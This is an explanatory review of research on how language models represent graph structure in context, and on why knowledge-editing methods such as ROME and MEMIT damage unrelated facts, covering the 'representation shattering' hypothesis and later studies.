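By then, two of the original authors had already revised their explanation. In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) argued that falling energy is a consequence, not the cause. If the model were minimising energy, they point out, the energy should go to zero, because zero-energy representations are easy to find. In their theory, attention repeatedly averages over related words. Within each layer, a word's representations settle as the prompt grows, which may be why the grid takes time to appear. From layer to layer, the averaging removes sharp differences between neighbours and leaves the broad shape of the graph.

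This is close to Arditi's blending step, repeated many times. Yang and colleagues assume certain attention patterns, which they describe as a generalisation of induction heads. They do not derive these patterns from training, but they found that the patterns cover over 70% of the attention connections in a real model. The theory also predicts that the model should tolerate mistakes in the prompt. When 1% of the steps in the walk jumped to a random word, the model's own predictions eventually became error-free.

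Other experiments suggest that word-for-word copying does not fully explain the results. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each place on a hidden grid four words with related meanings, such as animals. As a walk moved between places, the prompt showed one of each place's four words at random. The researchers kept certain pairs of words from neighbouring places out of the prompt. Gemma-2-27B still rated these unseen neighbours above words from unlinked places, though the effect was weaker than for pairs it had seen. Exact copying cannot produce this result, but a looser kind of copying might, since the words at each place were already similar.

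Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring. When the prompt contained equal amounts of both, Llama-3.1-8B represented both shapes at once, in separate directions. The researchers argue that copying alone would have blended them. They also took the model's internal state at the last word of a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt. The model then favoured grid neighbours, including links that the ring prompt had never shown. However, the inserted state came from a prompt that did show grid links, and by the late layers it may already have contained the copied answer, which weakens this evidence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model uses copying and a representation of the overall structure in parallel.

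On the plain grid task, copying now looks like the better explanation for most of the model's accuracy. Researchers who use the task have begun to allow for this. For example, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which compares model designs, notes when copying a word seen earlier becomes possible. The finding that representations take on the shape of the graph has held up much better, since Arditi reproduced it, as did Yang and colleagues.

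It is less clear that models can use the grid for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of geometry in four other models. After the walk, they showed the models examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it, and the models had to apply it to a new case. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right only about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt included every word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty.

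Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which reason in writing before they answer. These models did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

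## Why can editing one fact in a language model damage others?

If a model uses the arrangement of its representations to answer questions, then changing its weights to alter one fact could spoil the arrangement for many other facts. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi and colleagues propose that this is why knowledge editing often goes wrong.

Knowledge editing changes a trained model's weights to replace one fact with another. It takes less compute than retraining the model whenever something in the world changes. An ideal edit would change only that fact and whatever follows from it. Earlier studies had found that real edits also impair a model's recall of unrelated facts and its reasoning, but they mostly measured the damage without explaining it.

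According to the paper's contributions statement, Nishi and Lubana conceived the project and designed the main experiments, with input from Rahul Ramesh and Mikail Khona. Nishi proposed the shattering hypothesis with Lubana and Tanaka, led the experiments on the artificial problem, and ran the tests on ready-made language models with Okawa. He also wrote the appendix and co-wrote the paper with Ramesh and Lubana.

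### How ROME rewrites a fact

Most of the experiments use ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a 2022 method. ROME changes a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token's representation separately after attention has mixed in information from other tokens. It treats the layer's last table of weights, W, as a memory. The input, a list of numbers called the key k, represents an entity such as "Paris", and the output, the value Wk, encodes facts about that entity.

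To edit a fact, ROME first averages the entity's key over many random contexts, which gives k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for disturbing what the model otherwise says about the entity. Finally, it changes W so that k\* produces v\*:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the value the edit needs and the value the memory gives now. The rest is a row of numbers whose product with k\* is exactly 1, so W_new k\* = v\*. C records which entries of the keys tend to be large together, and using it shifts the change away from directions that many keys use. The method is called "rank-one" because the added table is a single column multiplied by a single row.

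The same formula gives the side effects. Any other key k receives the same change, multiplied by

s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Suppose for simplicity that C makes no difference and k\* is (1, 0). For the key (0, 1), s is 0 and nothing changes. For the key (0.6, 0.8), s is 0.6, so the entity with that key gets 60% of a change meant for another entity. An edit is perfectly local only if s is 0 for every other key.

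### Three rings of 2,048 entities

When a real fact is edited in a language model, it is often unclear what else should change. If an edit replaces Michael Jordan with Reggie Miller as basketball's most valuable player in 1998, should the model's answers also change to say that Jordan's team missed the finals? Nishi and colleagues avoided this problem by building a knowledge graph, a set of entities joined by named relations, in which the consequences of each fact are clear.

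Their graph has 2,048 entities, arranged in three separate rings, each in its own random order. On each ring, eight relations name the entities one to four steps away in either direction, which makes 24 relations in all. These facts depend on each other: if B comes one step after A, then A comes one step before B. A two-layer transformer learned the graph from random walks that alternated entities and relations. Three tests then measured what it knew:

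- **Direct recall** asks for facts that were in the training data.
- **Logical inference** asks for a fact whose reverse was in the training data, such as what comes before B when the model has seen only what comes after A.
- **Compositional inference** asks the model to follow two relations in a row, in combinations that were not in the training data.

Before any edits, the model did well on all three, so it had learned more than a list of facts. Its representations of the entities also formed rings in the right order.

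The researchers then made two kinds of edit. A corrective edit fixes a fact the model had got wrong. A counterfactual edit replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, and its distance is the number of steps between the two answers on the ring. The table shows results for ROME on the ring that contained the edited fact, with losses in percentage points. R measures how far the representations moved.

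| Measure | Before editing | Corrective edit | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 94–99% | −22.0 | −1.5 | −67.0 | −77.1 | −77.9 |
| Logical inference | 94–99% | −22.2 | −1.4 | −67.2 | −77.1 | −78.0 |
| Compositional inference | 79–94% | −29.6 | −5.3 | −73.2 | −80.4 | −80.6 |
| Distortion R | 0 | not tabled | 1.80 | 21.93 | 26.22 | 27.90 |

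These are average losses from individual edits. Correcting one mistake reduced the model's recall by over a fifth, and making one counterfactual edit at distance 4 reduced it by more than three quarters. Recall fell almost as much on the other two rings, though no fact about them should have changed. At distance 4, direct recall fell by 75.4 points on the ring whose facts ROME was supposed to protect and by 77.9 points on the ring that was not involved in the edit.

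Most of the damage appears as the distance increases from 1 to 2. All four distances are short compared with the 1,024 steps to the farthest entity on a ring, and the hypothesis does not explain why two steps do so much more harm than one.

### Measuring representation shattering

Nishi and colleagues call the distortion "representation shattering". They hypothesize that a model places related entities on an orderly shape, such as a ring, and that an edit has to bend or break this shape to fit the new fact. The farther the new answer is from the old one on the shape, the worse the distortion should be.

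To measure it, they list the distances between all pairs of entities' representations, before and after the edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

Each D is a table of distances, and the double bars mean squaring all the entries, adding them up and taking the square root. Take four points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Neighbours are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart and opposite points are 2 apart, so the squared distances add up to 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 16. If one point moves to the centre, it is now 1 away from each of the others. Two distances have changed by 0.41 and one by 1, and the squares of these changes add up to 1.34. R is therefore √(1.34/16) ≈ 0.29. (The full table lists every pair twice, which makes no difference to the ratio.)

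R can rise even when the shape stays intact. Swapping two neighbouring points on the circle again gives an R of about 0.29, and doubling all the distances gives an R of 1. The researchers chose to count swaps because an entity that has moved to another's place no longer stands in the right relation to the rest. A high R therefore shows only that entities have moved, and one has to look at the plots to see whether the ring has broken.

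To make the plots easier to read, the researchers chose which entities to show partly based on the edited model's answers. Bad answers alone could therefore make a plot messier. The appendix also has plots made without this selection, and in those the rings still flatten and clump as the edit distance grows.

The paper does not state whether the R values in its tables are percentages, so readers can use them to compare one edit with another but not to judge the absolute size of the distortion.

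Across the corrective edits, R and the loss of accuracy rose together, and a straight line through the results accounts for about 90% of the variation in the loss (r² = 0.905). The model that lost the least accuracy still had its ring.

### Months, cities and ready-made models

To see whether the same thing happens in a real language model, Nishi and Okawa edited the order of the months in Llama 3 8B. For example, the model should complete "January is followed eight months later by the month of" with "September". The edits changed this to August, July or June, which are at distances of 1, 2 and 3 months from the correct answer. With twelve months and three offsets, such as "eight months later", there were 36 edits for each distance. They used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can write many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

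As the distance grew, the ring of months became more distorted, and the model scored lower on MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice test that has little to do with the calendar. This is the paper's best evidence that the effect matters outside the artificial problem. But the experiment tested only one set of facts and three distances, and it used dozens of edits, whereas one edit was enough in the artificial problem.

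Each month was also the subject of three edits. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) reports that MEMIT performs worse when several edits share a subject, because the same key then has to produce different values. This could explain some of the damage to Llama, but probably not why the damage grew with distance, since the number of edits per month was the same each time.

The other tests support only part of the hypothesis. In Mamba 2.8B, a language model that is not a transformer, the ring of months also became more distorted with distance. The researchers could not run the benchmark on this version of Mamba because it had not been trained to follow instructions, so the test does not show whether the edits also damaged its performance. They also used ROME to move 25 European cities to other countries in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Moving a city to the farthest country, as measured in the model's representations,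 gave an R about 15% higher on average than moving it to the nearest. The cities and countries did not form a recognisable shape before the edits.

### Does the distortion cause the damage?

Nishi and colleagues argue that varying the edit distance is close to manipulating the geometry itself, and they consider their results compelling evidence of a causal link, though they do not claim formal proof. But a longer edit distance may also require a larger change to the weights, which could distort the representations and separately make the answers less accurate. A more direct test would distort the representations without an edit, or repair them after one, and measure whether accuracy fell or recovered. Park and colleagues moved individual words' representations directly in the grid experiments, but the editing paper has no such test.

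The appendix reports the same experiments with MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, all successors to ROME. The table below shows the results for the ring not involved in the edit. Each cell gives the values for distances 2, 3 and 4.

| Method | Recall lost, corrective edit | Recall lost, counterfactual edits | Distortion R, counterfactual edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.8 | 67.0, 76.1, 77.9 | 21.9, 26.5, 28.7 |
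| MEMIT | 6.5 | 51.9, 64.0, 70.3 | 7.5, 8.4, 7.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.8 | 47.5, 59.6, 66.1 | 6.9, 7.6, 7.0 |
| PMET | 2.0 | 43.4, 44.3, 52.7 | 6.1, 5.8, 6.3 |

Nishi and colleagues conclude that distortion (R) grows with distance for every method. This is clearly true between distances 1 and 2, since R is only about 1.8 at distance 1. Beyond distance 2, it holds only for ROME. With AlphaEdit, R is almost the same at distances 2 and 4, but the loss of recall rises from 47.5 to 66.1 points. At distance 4, MEMIT causes about a quarter as much distortion as ROME but 90% as much damage.

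So R separates harmless edits from harmful ones but poorly predicts how harmful an edit will be. One possible reason is that 2,048 entities share each ring, so neighbours are very close together. Small movements could then put the wrong entity where the correct one should be without changing the overall distances much. If so, the shattering hypothesis could still be right even though R measures shattering poorly.

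The results for AlphaEdit are also surprising because the method comes with a theoretical guarantee that edits do not disrupt the knowledge it is meant to preserve, as K S and Hariharan (2026) explain in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. To protect that knowledge, AlphaEdit changes the weights only in directions that the preserved facts do not use. The model in the artificial task represents each token with only 24 numbers and has to store about 49,000 facts, so it may have few unused directions left. If so, the task exaggerates how much damage an edit does to a larger model.

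### What later studies found

In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) also used ROME on models trained on artificial graphs, and found much more limited damage. Their graphs had 200 entities and 50 relations, with links placed at random instead of in rings, and their models had 6, 12 or 24 layers. After an edit, the models still gave the right answer for over 99% of facts that shared only the relation with the edited one, compared with between 17% and 57% of facts about the same subject.

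This fits the formula for s, because facts about the same subject have similar keys. In the smallest model on one of the graphs, the edit affected facts that shared its subject five times as strongly as facts that shared its relation. It is harder to explain why the damage in the ring experiments spread to everything. The rings may have made the facts more dependent on one another, as the shattering hypothesis implies, or the model may have been too small to keep them separate. Neither study varied both the graph's structure and the model's size, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

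Takahashi and colleagues also checked whether edits that moved the subject's representation farther did more damage. On the graph that looked more like real-world knowledge, where a few entities had many links, the rank correlation was 0.64 for the 6-layer model and 0.71 for the 12-layer model. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.) For the 24-layer model, which lost the most facts about edited subjects, it was −0.05. The number of links an entity had was a better predictor there, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94.

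In larger models, side effects do reach other subjects. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tried to predict these effects before an edit by measuring how similarly a model represents two facts at a single middle layer. They tested this with five editing methods on three models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The more similar the two representations, the more an edit to one fact changed the model's output for the other, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.92. In one model, facts with similar representations formed a cluster that covered 397 subjects.

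The true relationship is probably weaker than those figures suggest. Baser and colleagues chose their 1,000 pairs of facts to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to raise a correlation. For Llama 3, their main table gives 0.80 to 0.88, but another table, apparently for the same comparison, gives 0.62 to 0.71. They also point out that their evidence is correlational. Still, the evidence fits part of the explanation in Nishi and colleagues' conclusion, which is that models store unrelated facts in overlapping parts of the same space, so changing one can disturb the others. It does not show that an orderly shape has to break for an edit to disturb other facts.

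Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, adopt the term "representation shattering" and offer a theory of why small edits can have large effects. A model's representations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the spread in the widest direction was 75 million times that in the narrowest. They therefore measure each change against what is normal for its direction:

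relative change = size of the shift / usual size of the variation in that direction

A shift of 0.1 is 1% of the usual variation in a direction where that variation is 10, but ten times the usual variation in a direction where it is 0.01. R would barely change in the second case, because the directions with large variation dominate the distances between representations. This is another possible reason the newer methods do so much damage at a low R.

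Ren and colleagues compared relative change with performance over a series of edits, because the theory does not assume that the narrow directions matter for the model's answers. Larger changes went with worse results on unrelated facts for ROME (rank correlation −0.91) and MEMIT (−0.73), but there was almost no correlation for AlphaEdit (0.03). As in the ring experiments, distortion predicts harm less well for AlphaEdit than for ROME.

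### Whether to edit weights at all

ROME and its successors all locate the part of the network that seems to hold a fact and edit that part. Nishi and colleagues argue that this approach may need rethinking, because a local change to the weights can distort a structure that many facts share. They also suggest screening editing methods on artificial tasks like theirs, since researchers probably shouldn't trust a method at scale if it fails on a simple graph. In a summary for general readers, they call shattering a "practical warning signal for risky edits". R could be used this way to tell mild edits from severe ones, but it has to be computed after the edit, when one could also just test the model.

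Good tests of model editing are hard to design. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) argues that the usual checks for side effects miss much of the change in a model's behaviour, partly because they compare its answers with a fixed answer key that may not match the answers it gave before the edit. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that many apparently successful edits rely on meaningless shortcuts. The ring task avoids the first problem because the researchers know which facts the model had learned before each edit.

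Nishi and colleagues mention alternatives to editing, including further training on artificial documents that state the new fact, and retrieval, where a program looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Ren and colleagues give strong evidence for retrieval. On an 8-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek, a simple retrieval method averaged 60 points out of 100 on four tests after a long series of updates, compared with 24 for AlphaEdit, the best of the methods that changed the weights. Retrieval makes answers slower, because the program has to search and the prompt gets longer. Ren and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit barely affected mathematical reasoning even after 100 edits, so not every edited model loses its general abilities.

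Other researchers are still trying to make editing safer. *ManiEdit* (2026) cites the shattering paper for the claim that disrupting a model's geometry can impair its general abilities, and proposes a method meant to preserve that geometry over a series of edits. *KLOD* (2026) limits unwanted changes in the probabilities the model gives to other answers, rather than trying to protect the geometry directly.
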